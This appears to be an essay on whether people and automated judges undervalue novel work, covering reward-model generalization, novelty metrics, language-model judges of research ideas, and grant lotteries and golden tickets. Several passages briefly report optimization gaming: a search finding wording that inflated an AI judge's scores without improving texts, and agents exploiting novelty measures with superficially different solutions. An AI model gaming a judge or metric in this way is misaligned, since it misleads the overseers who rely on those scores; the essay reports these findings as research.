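A reward model learns from comparisons of outputs a system has already produced, but an open-ended system goes on to produce outputs that resemble those less and less. The model then predicts preferences less accurately for the new outputs than for outputs like those it learned from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this a *reward-model generalization gap*. A test set drawn from the old comparisons won't reveal the gap, because the model can still score well on it.

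Even crude changes to a response can make a reward model less accurate. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reward model agreed with human preferences 72.3% of the time on familiar kinds of response and 65.7% after researchers replaced some of the words at random. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing. The loss could be smaller or larger for a coherent but unfamiliar response, because replacing words at random doesn't produce a novel idea.

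The data are also likely to be worst for the most novel outputs, where the reward model needs them most. Raters know least about these outputs, so they should make more errors when comparing them, and there are fewer such comparisons. Suppose raters pick the better of two familiar outputs 80% of the time but the better of two novel ones only 55% of the time. Identifying the better novel output with the same confidence would take about 56 times as many comparisons. If bias lowers the 55% to 45%, more comparisons will not help, because raters will pick the worse output more often than the better one.

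The reward model must therefore extrapolate from its weakest data, and it can fail in two ways. It may have learned that typical things score well and so undervalue everything strange. The search then stays close to what people already know, and the outputs look overly cautious. Or the reward model's errors may be large in both directions. The search will then find the strange outputs that the model overrates and produce more of them, so the system will appear to favor nonsense.

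Collecting new ratings as the search proceeds should help with the lack of data. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* compared a search that kept updating its model of which solutions were similar with one that learned this only at the start, from random solutions. On a robot arm task, the first scored 72.5 out of 100 for the quality and range of its solutions, and the second scored 54.5. A search that used the true measure of similarity scored 74.8. But the researchers simulated the feedback by computing it from the arm's actual position, so it was accurate however novel the solution was. New ratings from people who are confused by novel solutions might help much less.

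Biased ratings could plausibly cause a search to fail, but each step in that argument needs its own evidence. There is fair evidence that reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar responses and that many ratings are unstable. The evidence that raters undervalue good novel work comes mostly from other settings, such as grant review and the circus, and even there it is mixed.

### What an outside test changes

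In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that one commentator, a professional of the highest rank, called it very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. The part of AlphaGo that had learned to predict human moves estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players came to admire the move.

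If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on people's ratings of single moves, a typicality bias of $\gamma = 2$ would have widened the gap between conventional moves and move 37. A conventional move with a 50% chance in the human data would start out 5,000 times as probable as move 37. After training, it would be 25 million times as probable, unless the raters had seen the merit of move 37. The commentators' first reactions suggest that raters would have missed it. But AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, and the rules of Go, not human opinions of its moves, decided who had won.

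(One victory doesn't prove that one move was good, since Lee might have lost because of later mistakes. The better evidence for AlphaGo's judgment is the huge number of practice games behind it.)

Training a system on real results rather than opinions doesn't remove the problem of extrapolation. In AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol, Lee played a surprising 78th move and went on to win. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis reported that AlphaGo went wrong on the next move, but that its estimate of its chances didn't fall until around move 87. That estimate came from a network trained on game results, and it still misjudged an unusual position. The difference from training on opinions is that the game soon exposed the error, and DeepMind could use such defeats to improve the program.

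Mathematics has an even stricter test, the machine-checked proof, in which a small program verifies that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack fruit. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but they couldn't check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to write out the whole proof in a form that software could check. The software checks only whether each step follows the rules, not whether the argument looks plausible, so it would treat a proof in a style no mathematician has ever seen the same way as one from a textbook.

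In the reward formula, a perfect checker makes $\alpha$ zero. Every correct answer then earns the same reward, so in theory the trained model should keep correct answers in the same proportions as the base model, but in practice it may not. On a set of school maths problems, reinforcement learning with checkable answers removed 37% of the base model's diversity from Olmo 3's Instruct version, as the model settled on the most common correct method. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this can happen because a real model usually can't reproduce the ideal mixture of correct answers exactly, and when $\beta$ is small, a narrow set of reliable answers scores better than a wide set with a few errors. Olmo 3's developers used no penalty for moving away from the base model, so $\beta$ was in effect zero. Yet versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to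 reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity on average across all the tasks, so the outcome depends on the training that comes before reinforcement learning.

A checker also can't determine which true statements are worth proving. Somebody could generate correct sums forever. In the *OMNI* project, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues make the same point about robots, which could keep learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. If a language model labelled a task boring, their system cut the chance of practising it to a thousandth of what it would have been. This worked well for tasks like collecting six pieces of wood instead of five. But if the model had mislabelled a strange but valuable task as boring, the system would almost never have practised it. An outside test can protect a novel answer to a question that someone has already chosen, but people's taste may still determine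 which questions are asked.

### What nobody has measured

No published study seems to have measured how rating errors change as an open-ended system's outputs become more novel. The closest studies each cover only part of this question. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality, but in ordinary chatbot answers and without an independent measure of quality. The robot-arm experiment produced increasingly novel solutions but used simulated raters. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) found that people's ratings of creative texts correlated with an AI judge's scores, though some search methods more often produced texts that the AI judge overrated. The study used the human ratings as the standard, so it couldn't show where people were wrong.

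Such a study is feasible in any field where work can be tested without relying on human judgment. For instance, researchers could run an open-ended search for detector designs and save samples from each stage. People would compare pairs of designs without seeing the simulator's results, and some would judge the same pairs again a few weeks later. The researchers could then check whether errors became more common as the designs became stranger, and whether people wrongly rejected the stranger design more often than they wrongly chose it. The pairs would need similar performance gaps at every stage, because small differences are hard to judge even between familiar designs. The result might not carry over to poems or philosophical arguments, which have no simulator.

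## Computed measures of novelty and automated judges

To learn whether people make more mistakes as detector designs get stranger, researchers would need a measure of strangeness that doesn't depend on the raters. Several such measures exist. They all compare an artifact with earlier ones, but they use different features, and the choice of features largely determines what counts as novel. Developers have also begun to use language models to judge novelty or interest. These models learned from human text, so they may share the human preference for the familiar.

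### Computing novelty

The medical school's grant experiment measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that were new to the medical literature. A proposal with $N$ keywords contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so one with 12 keywords, about the average in the experiment, has 66 pairs. If 3 of them are new, the proposal scores 3/66, or 4.5%.

This calculation can rate a proposal as novel even if its keywords make no sense together. According to *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, the librarian who coded the proposals had 26,579 keywords to choose from. These allow about 353 million pairs, of which about 185 million had already appeared by 2010. Keywords drawn at random would therefore produce about 48% new pairs on average, more than ten times the share in the example above. The measure can also miss real novelty, because a proposal about something that has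 no keyword yet may look ordinary.

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked instead at the journals that papers cite. In a collection of 17.9 million papers, they counted how often each pair of journals appeared together in the reference lists of a given year. They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number to and from each paper the same, to see how often each pair would appear by chance. The score for a pair is

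$$z = \frac{\text{observed count} - \text{average count after shuffling}}{\text{standard deviation after shuffling}}.$$

Suppose a pair of journals appears 40 times, and shuffling produces it 100 times on average with a standard deviation of 10. Then $z$ is −6, which means scientists combine the two journals less often than chance would predict. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a $z$ of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

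A reference list contains many pairs, so Uzzi and colleagues summarised each paper by its median score and its 10th percentile, the score that only a tenth of its pairs fall below. A paper with a median of 120 and a 10th percentile of −6 draws mostly on familiar combinations, with a few unusual ones. Among papers from the 1990s with both a high median and a 10th percentile below zero, 9.1% were in the most cited 5% after eight years, compared with 2.1% of papers with neither.

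This measure depends on what authors choose to cite, so an author who presents a radical idea through familiar sources will score as conventional. Uzzi and colleagues point out that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although his new calculus had helped him find them. An author can also score as novel by adding a few irrelevant citations from a distant field.

Other measures compare the texts themselves. An *embedding* model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Treating two lists $a$ and $b$ as arrows, a common measure of distance is

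$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A text's novelty can then be its distance from the closest earlier text. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If a new text is at (0.6, 0.8) and the earlier texts are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the distances are 0.4 and 0.2, so its novelty is 0.2.

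*Novelty search*, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, uses distance to decide which artifacts to develop further. The software keeps an archive of earlier artifacts and gives each new artifact $x$ its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ in the archive:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x,\mu_i).$$

Suppose the artifacts are robots in a maze, and the designer describes each robot by where it stops. A new robot stops at (3, 4), and earlier ones stopped at (0, 0), (3, 0), (6, 8) and (10, 4), which are 5, 4, 5 and 7 units away. With $k = 3$, the new robot scores (4 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 4.7. The software breeds new robots from the high scorers, so the search spreads to places that no robot has reached, whether or not they are near the exit. But a robot that moves in a completely new way gets no credit for it if it stops where others have stopped.

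### Noise and new wording

Describing artifacts in more detail doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a novelty search produces images of 10,000 black or white pixels and measures the distance between two images by the number of pixels that differ. Two images of random static differ in about 5,000 pixels. Even if the archive holds a thousand static images, the next one will typically differ from its nearest neighbour in more than 4,800 pixels, so static keeps scoring as novel. A drawing of a skull with a redesigned jaw might differ from the previous skull in only 500.

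Zhang, Lehman and colleagues warn in *OMNI* that an AI agent can exploit a novelty measure by producing many trivial solutions that differ only superficially. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness excludes random noise by requiring artifacts to be learnable as well as novel, but the novelty formulas don't include that requirement.

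New wording can also make an old idea look new. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) tested ten systems for this and other failures without using human ratings of novelty. They scored a paper against a collection of earlier work, changed the collection and checked whether the score moved in the right direction. For example, adding a copy of the paper should lower its novelty score. The table shows how often the score fell when they added an exact copy, a paraphrase, or a quarter of the paper's claims, reworded and scattered across other papers.

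| System | Exact copy | Paraphrase | Scattered claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest embedding | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| Word-overlap check (ARC) | 100% | 60% | 2% |
| Claim-by-claim comparison (NovaScore) | 73% | 49% | 43% |
| Language model with literature search (AI Scientist) | 70% | 73% | 50% |
| Language model with retrieved papers (RAG-Novelty) | 28% | 26% | 24% |

Embeddings handle paraphrase much better than word overlap does, at least when the whole paper is paraphrased. They are much less effective when the parts of an idea already exist in several places. In 197 real cases, a conference reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding that work to the collection lowered the nearest-embedding score in only 25% of them. The named work was typically the paper's eighth-closest neighbour, but this measure uses only the closest. Averaging over about 20 neighbours,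 much as novelty search does, would have counted the named work in more than half the cases.

The tests are also lenient, because a system passes if the novelty score it gives a paper falls at all. Even so, no system reliably gave a paper a lower score when comparing it with later work, which should include some of the paper's ideas.

The most useful system may be OpenNovelty, which uses a language model to write an assessment that cites earlier work instead of giving a score. A reader can check a citation more easily than a distance of 0.2. Liu and Zhai found that OpenNovelty correctly traced the lack of novelty to the planted text for every exact copy, at least 96% of paraphrases and more than three quarters of scattered claims. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases.

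### Language models that score novelty

Schopf and Färber (2026) tested whether language models agree with human experts about novelty in *Is this Idea Novel?* Their benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 research ideas from papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Each idea has a score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative), based on the average rating from the paper's reviewers. Seven models scored 277 of the ideas after reading the titles and abstracts of related papers.

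The models gave reasons similar to the reviewers' but different scores. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new. But its scores were off by an average of 0.93 points, whereas answering 3 every time would have been off by 0.86.

Average error favours a judge that gives middling scores. On F1, a measure of correct classification that weights the five scores equally, GPT-5 got 17.2 out of 100, and always answering 3 would have got 9.6. However, GPT-5 identified none of the 34 ideas that reviewers had rated 5 and none of the 15 they had rated 1. A judge that never recognises the most novel work is of little use to an open-ended search. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may do better.

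*NoveltyScope* (Tian and Liang, 2026) divides the task of judging novelty among four copies of a model. One argues that a paper isn't novel, another argues that it is, a third chooses a score and a fourth checks the decision. Tian and Liang tested this on 50 papers from RINoBench, ten for each score.

| Test | Method | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| RINoBench, 277 ideas | Always answer 3 | 0.86 |
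| RINoBench, 277 ideas | GPT-5 | 0.93 |
| NoveltyScope, 50 papers | Always answer 3 | 1.20 |
| NoveltyScope, 50 papers | Guess at random | 1.60 |
| NoveltyScope, 50 papers | Embedding distance | 1.68 |
| NoveltyScope, 50 papers | Gemini, one judge | 1.48 |
| NoveltyScope, 50 papers | Gemini, four roles | 1.26 |
| NoveltyScope, 50 papers | Qwen3, one judge | 1.22 |
| NoveltyScope, 50 papers | Qwen3, four roles | 1.16 |

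Only Qwen3 with four roles did better than always answering 3, by a total of two points across 50 papers. Tian and Liang report no margins of error. They also told the single judge to prefer a 3 when the evidence was mixed and discouraged the four-role judge from defaulting to 3, so the improvement may come from the instructions rather than the roles.

All these figures are calculated as if the reviewers were right. But ICLR had reviewers rate "novelty and significance" together, once for a paper's technical side and once for its empirical side, so a dull new idea could get the same score as an important old one. Schopf and Färber also dropped every paper whose ratings differed by more than one point, which removed nearly half of them. If novel work divides judges, as the *Shark Tank* study found, this step will have removed some of the most unusual ideas. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), a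 later attempt to improve model judges, uses the same scale and still measures error by distance from the human scores.

An automated judge can match reviewers' novelty ratings without assessing novelty. Liu and Zhai took ICLR papers whose reviewers agreed that they were very high or very low in novelty. In at least 93% of cases, the high-novelty papers were accepted and the low-novelty papers were rejected. RAG-Novelty's scores correlated at 0.69 with the reviewers' ratings of technical novelty, far higher than any other system's. But the correlation was still 0.68 when Liu and Zhai replaced the related work RAG-Novelty had retrieved for each paper with another paper's, and it disappeared when only accepted papers were considered. RAG-Novelty was apparently judging how good a paper sounded from its title and abstract.

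Human ratings also can't show whether a model is free of human bias. If reviewers underrate a good but strange idea and a model rates it correctly, a benchmark based on their ratings will count the model's answer as an error.

### Letting a model steer the search

In *OMNI*, language models choose what an AI agent should practise. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a simplified version of the game Minecraft, with 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 they considered boring and 1,023 that were too hard for the agent. An agent that practised tasks at random learned 3 of the interesting ones, and an agent that practised tasks on which its success rate was changing learned 9. When a language model also filtered out the boring tasks, the agent learned 14, and it learned more tasks overall, 82 compared with 55.

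The researchers had decided in advance that numerical variations were boring, and the language model mostly labelled them that way. This shows that a model can reproduce a distinction people find obvious, which is useful when there are too many tasks for people to sort, but not that it would identify an interesting task people would overlook. In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 suggested slicing a potato, picking up a knife and finding the coffee machine, all of which would occur to most people in a kitchen.

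*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* uses a grid to stop a search from settling on one kind of artifact. In its poetry experiment, GPT-4 sorted poems into five genres and five tones and rated each poem from 1 to 10. The software kept the highest-rated poem in each of the 25 cells. After 200 attempts, the ratings of these poems added up to 130. When GPT-4 wrote 200 poems without the search, the top ratings in each cell added up to 76.

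The grid encourages variety only in the ways people have chosen. GPT-4 had to assign each poem to the closest genre on the list, so it would file a poem in an entirely new form under haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick or hymn. The software would then discard the poem if that cell already held one with a higher rating. In another experiment, the grid sorted stories about a spy and a politician by which character was the hero. Many of the resulting stories neglected the interaction between the two characters, which a writer would care about.

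For stories and opinion pieces, human raters (the researchers and some colleagues) agreed with the AI judge about a text's category 83% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 80% of the time. On quality, their ratings matched the judge's less closely among texts that the judge scored between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect that the search had found wording that raised the judge's score without improving the text.

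### Do model judges prefer the familiar?

Preference training makes a model's writing more predictable, partly because human raters favour typical text. The same training might teach the model to prefer predictable writing when it judges the work of others. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of small language models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They followed each from its base model through fine-tuning on example answers and training on preference pairs, and had every version write short stories and judge pairs of stories.

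Training changed the models' writing much more than their judging. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable each family's stories were using the other family's base model. By this measure, the trained versions' stories were less surprising per token than those of their own base model, by 7 to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% for Zephyr. But when the judges were asked which story was better, no trained version's estimated preference for the more predictable story was as much as one percentage point stronger than its base model's. The data can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

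OLMo-2's base model favoured the more predictable story by about 2.6 points in an average pair, before any preference training. This might reflect a bias towards the familiar learned from ordinary text. But the two stories in a pair always came from different stages of training, so the base model may instead have favoured the story from the better-trained model.

Training made the judges unreliable at saying which of two stories was more creative. Nik Khah and Bahreini checked each judge's competence by pairing stories with copies whose words were in random order. The two base models chose the intact story 95% and 88% of the time. Every trained version failed the check, and one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. When asked which story was better, every version chose the intact one at least 88% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think that the Zephyr version that preferred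 scrambled copies treated "creative" as "unusual", with no minimum standard of quality. It had no bias against novelty, but it would fill an open-ended search with incoherent text.

They also tried to produce pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability, but could not do so reliably. Making the writer choose its words more randomly gave less predictable stories, but some were incoherent. In one, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and a character then asks how it can be missing from the map. In a blind reading of eight pairs, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story six times. A judge that marks down unpredictable text may therefore be marking down mistakes.

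Evidence of familiarity bias is stronger for images. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested the automatic metrics that developers use to check whether an image matches its prompt. In one pair of images, the prompt describes an animal by a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, and the other shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. A metric fails if it scores the cat at least as high as the cockroach. Other pairs contrast unusual objects with typical ones, or people who don't fit a social stereotype with people who do. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct image.

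| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human raters | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore (embeddings) | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| PickScore (trained on human preferences) | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| ImageReward (trained on human preferences) | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |

A metric that couldn't detect the number of branches and had no bias between the animals would be correct about half the time. CLIPScore and PickScore were correct much less often, so they appear to be biased towards the typical image. The results for GPT-5 are harder to interpret, because ties count as failures.

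PickScore did far worse than people, although it learned from people's choices. One possible reason is that those people chose the picture they preferred, while the raters in this test chose the one that matched the prompt. Most people probably like pictures of cats more than pictures of cockroaches, but they can set that aside when the question is about branches. PickScore may have accurately learned which pictures people prefer, then scored pictures by that preference instead of by how well they matched the prompt.

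Roy and colleagues also trained their own metric on 12,000 such pairs, and it chose the correct image at least 91% of the time in each category. Developers can therefore correct a known bias if they can supply the right answers, but they may not know those answers for work without precedent. Cockroaches and penguins are also familiar animals, if less typical ones, so the test doesn't show how these metrics would treat an image unlike anything in their training data.

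### Sharing human bias without human motives

A model judge has no career or rivals, so it should be free of the self-interest that might influence a grant reviewer. It can also compare an idea with thousands of papers. But it learned what good work looks like from what people wrote and rated, so it may fail to recognize good work that is unlike anything people have praised.

The studies suggest that models share the human bias toward the familiar to varying degrees. The image metrics showed it strongly, and at least two showed it more than people did on the same task. GPT-5 identified none of the ideas that reviewers considered most novel, but it also missed the least novel ones, so it may just tend to give middling scores. The story judges showed little sign that training had increased their preference for the predictable, and one preferred gibberish. None of these studies compared people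 and models on unprecedented work whose quality had been measured independently, so nobody knows which are more biased when judging such work.

One model's biases could also do more damage than one person's, because developers can use the same model to judge every artifact in a search. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests combining several models in the hope that they have different blind spots. Averaging a panel of human judges relies on the same reasoning and has the same weakness, since a shared bias doesn't average out. Models from different companies may share biases because they learned from much of the same human text.

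### Detecting difference and judging worth

Computed measures can handle much of the comparison between a new idea and earlier ones. People are often bad at this because they can't know everything that came before, but software with a good archive could find, for example, every earlier cycling jacket with turn signals. Researchers can also compute novelty before anyone rates the work, which keeps the raters' opinion of its quality out of the measure.

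Measures of novelty don't measure a paper's worth. When Liu and Zhai compared papers with the literature of an unrelated field instead of their own, the nearest-embedding score rose almost every time. A measure of difference should do this, but it means that work can score as extremely novel just because it belongs to another field. Even among papers with the most successful combination of novelty and convention that Uzzi and colleagues found, about 91 in 100 were outside the most cited 5%. To find out which papers are good, someone still has to run a simulation, check a proof, wait for results or rely on a person's judgment.

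A funder could reasonably use a novelty score to decide which proposals deserve a second reading, since reviewers may underrate an unfamiliar idea the first time they see it. Adding the score to a proposal's marks would be riskier. If new pairs of keywords earned points, applicants could raise their marks by mentioning an unrelated disease.

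## Lotteries and other funding rules meant to protect novel work

Funders can try to protect novel work without awarding points for novelty, by changing how they turn reviewers' opinions into decisions or what they expect of scientists after they win grants. They have tried several such rules, each meant to fix a different suspected fault in ordinary review.

| Rule | How it works | Suspected fault |
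|---|---|---|
| Partial lottery | Reviewers remove weak proposals, and the funder draws winners at random from some or all of the rest | Reviewers can't rank good proposals reliably, so small prejudices decide |
| Golden ticket | One reviewer can secure funding for a proposal against the rest of the panel | Averaging buries a proposal that only one person appreciates |
| Reserved scheme | The funder sets money aside for high-risk work | Risky proposals lose to safe ones with better preliminary results |
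| Programme director with discretion | One person chooses, and reviewers only advise | Panels settle on what nobody dislikes |
| Long grant that tolerates failure | The funder backs a scientist for years and forgives early setbacks | Scientists avoid risk because they need results in time for renewal |

A partial lottery makes sense if nobody on the panel can tell which of the good proposals is best, while a golden ticket makes sense only if at least one reviewer can.

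### Drawing lots among good proposals

Reviewers' rankings are least reliable near the cut-off. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an Australian study that estimated how the results would have changed if different reviewers had scored the same applications. Of the 620 applications that won grants, 59% would sometimes have lost, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications would have won every time. In the US, a stimulus law once gave the national heart institute enough money to fund 165 grants that its ranking would have rejected, as well as 458 that made the cut-off. A comparison of the two groups found no clear difference in citation impact per million dollars.

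If reviewers can't tell which of several close proposals is better, the funder loses little by drawing lots, and the draw keeps a mild dislike of novelty from deciding the outcome. Stafford (2025), in *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*, quotes a 1998 article in *The Lancet* by Daniel Greenberg, who wanted funders to let chance decide and then evaluate the science after a few years. So far, funders have learned more about the applicants than about the science.

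The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, began awarding its small grants by lottery in 2022. Its Fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the winners are drawn from the roughly 60% that pass. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so the increase in awards seems to come mostly from a change in who applied.

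Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the Academy's partly randomised grant scheme with two of its fellowship programmes and estimated that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year. They suggest that a wider pool could bring a wider range of ideas. That is plausible, but nobody has reported whether the winning projects are more novel. The published results cover only who applies and who wins. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because grants last up to two years, so the first three years were too short to show what the research produced.

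### The 1000 Ideas programme

More evidence about the research itself comes from Austria, where the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) launched its 1000 Ideas programme in 2019. The programme is a reserved scheme with a partial lottery, and it offers up to €175,000 over two years for radically new research. It funded 107 of the 1,135 applications it received between 2020 and 2025. FWF wanted a new procedure because its reviewers had to choose among very good applications based on very minor differences.

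Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, describe how an application gets through:

1. Two members of FWF's Scientific Board read the anonymous application and score it from 1 to 5 for its potential to transform a field and for its approach.
2. If it averages about 4 or more, two members of an international jury assess it. Jury members can also pick up applications that scored lower. The Board puts those on which its two scores differed by more than two points in a separate group.
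3. The jury recommends some proposals for immediate funding and names a further group as worthy of funding.
4. The Board draws a similar number of winners from that further group, using sealed letters. It never tells winners whether they owe their grant to the jury or to luck.

Some of the projects were clearly gambles. One team suspected that a particular receptor plays a part in cerebral malaria, and found that switching off the gene for it raised the survival of infected mice from 0% to 100%. In a survey of awardees, 21% reported failure, 34% reported none, and 45% were still working on their projects. Leaving out the unfinished projects, the failure rate is nearly 40%. Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, puts the share who missed their original aims at about a quarter. A scheme for risky research should have failures, but so would a scheme for careless research, so the failure rate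 alone is no evidence of good choices.

Vingre and colleagues also looked at whether the winners' citations varied more than those of scientists with FWF's ordinary project grants. The table gives the standard deviation of citations in the years after the decision, adjusted for field and for each group's average path.

| | 1000 Ideas | Ordinary project grants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who won | 3.01 | 2.45 |
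| Applicants who lost | 2.97 | 2.52 |

Winners' citations were more spread out in 1000 Ideas than in the other scheme, as a funder of risky work would hope. Vingre and colleagues attribute this to the programme, because the gap was statistically significant among winners and not among losers. But the gap among losers, who received no money from either scheme, was about four fifths as large. Most of the extra spread probably comes from the kind of scientist who applies to 1000 Ideas. The figures also cover everything these scientists published in those years, including work unrelated to the grant.

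On average, winning a 1000 Ideas grant didn't clearly increase a scientist's citations, make their papers more disruptive, or make those papers differ more in meaning from earlier work. Winners did start to cite a slightly wider range of fields than unsuccessful applicants, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The evaluation treats this as an increase in novelty, but its index measures only how diverse the cited fields are, so a paper could score high by combining fields that scientists often combine.

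### Can a draw favour novelty?

The evaluation claims that the lottery changed which scientists won. Outside the draw, applicants whose earlier papers had cited more diverse fields were less likely to win, by 2 percentage points per standard deviation. In the draw, they were about 10 points more likely to win. Applicants with more disruptive earlier papers also did better in the draw, and those with more citations did worse. Vingre and colleagues conclude that the lottery gives more weight to novelty.

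In a fair draw, every proposal in the pool has the same chance, so any link between an applicant's past work and winning must come from luck or from differences between one year's draw and another's. Vingre and colleagues acknowledge that the pool was small, and luck can produce large patterns in small samples. One of their estimates implies that a standard deviation more disruption in an applicant's past papers raised their chance in the draw by 53 percentage points, an effect that fairly drawing sealed letters would not produce repeatedly.

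A draw can stop the jury from favoring the more conventional proposals in the pool. FWF could measure this benefit by asking the jury to secretly mark the proposals it would have picked, then comparing those with the whole pool.

The jury may have favored risky ideas. Among applicants who won outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea had carried a significant chance of failure, compared with 46% of those who entered the draw and 40% of those whom reviewers had rejected. Only 30 outright winners answered, and they did so after learning the result, so the difference could be due to chance or hindsight. If it is real, the jury's instructions or the anonymous applications would explain it, since the draw was not used to choose these winners.

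### Bias before the draw

The main objection to partial lotteries is that someone still has to decide which proposals enter the draw. In *Sceptics and champions*, Davies and Ingram ask whether reviewers' biases simply move to that earlier decision. In their trial at the University of Leeds, reviewers rejected 14 of 26 new proposals, funded six outright, and entered the remaining six in a draw for a single grant. Chance had very little effect on the outcome, and a reviewer who disliked unusual ideas could have kept them out through answers to yes-or-no questions. One requirement for entering the draw, for example, was that a proposal's aims be achievable in the time available, which is harder to show for an untried method.

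How much reviewers' bias affects the results of a lottery depends on the minimum quality the funder requires for entry. In the earlier example, familiar and unfamiliar ideas were equally good on average, but judges assessed the unfamiliar ones less precisely. Suppose equal numbers of each apply, and the funder picks winners at random from all proposals whose estimated quality is above the minimum. Suppose also that reviewers are biased and take 5 points off their estimate for every unfamiliar idea.

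| Minimum estimate | Unfamiliar share of winners, unbiased reviewers | Unfamiliar share of winners, biased reviewers | Average quality of winners, biased reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9% | 0.3% | 64.5 |
| 55 | 31% | 4% | 60.6 |
| 50 | 50% | 21% | 57.2 |
| 45 | 55% | 41% | 54.0 |

With a minimum of 60, only about 7% of proposals qualify, much as in an ordinary competition, and a draw among them would do almost nothing for unfamiliar ideas. With a minimum of 45, unfamiliar ideas win 41% of the grants despite the bias, but the average winner is about 10 points worse. So the objection is right about draws with a high minimum, but a draw with a low minimum does avoid much of the bias. The drop in average quality is easier to accept for small grants, and for a funder that cares more about a few outstanding results than about the average.

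On this reasoning, the British Academy's draw, which about 60% of applicants reach, should protect unusual work better than the draw in Austria's 1000 Ideas programme. In one recent call, the Austrian programme's Board passed only 50 to 60 of about 220 applications to the jury for a full assessment. Reviewers there told Vingre and colleagues that they often found ideas from outside their own field more exciting, and that they were more critical of ideas close to it. Boudreau and colleagues found the same tendency in their medical school experiment. Hiding applicants' names doesn't prevent this, because reviewers are reacting to the content.

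### Golden tickets

The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used a golden ticket in its Villum Experiment scheme since 2017. Under the 2025 process, described in the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three members of a 21-person international panel independently rate each anonymous application, and each member can cast one "decisive vote". The foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. Its *Villum Experiment 2025* gives the purpose as increasing diversity and respecting "the uniqueness of outliers".

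Evidence about the results comes mainly from asking grant holders. Kjær and Høg (2023), in *Fun and less fun funding*, interviewed 24 of them, who found the research more fun than work on mainstream grants and the conditions less intrusive. Both may encourage bolder work, but the interviews don't show whether the decisive votes went to the right proposals.

Reviewers would often have a use for a golden ticket. In data that Wang examined from a Swiss funder, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who rated them above the funding line. It is harder to tell whether such a reviewer knows something that the others don't.

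Suppose three reviewers give a proposal 80, 40 and 40. As in the earlier example, ideas have an average quality of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If each reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 20, the best estimate of the proposal's quality is about 51. Only the average score matters in this case, so the estimate would be the same if all three reviewers had given it 53. But if the reviewer who gave 80 is a specialist whose error has a standard deviation of only 5, the best estimate is 71, and the panel would be wrong to outvote that reviewer. If the specialist is instead one of the two who gave 40, the estimate is 44.

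If specialists tend to be harsher on their own field, the only reviewer who wants to use a golden ticket on a proposal will often be the one who understands it least. To prevent this, a funder could let reviewers use their tickets only on work they know well.

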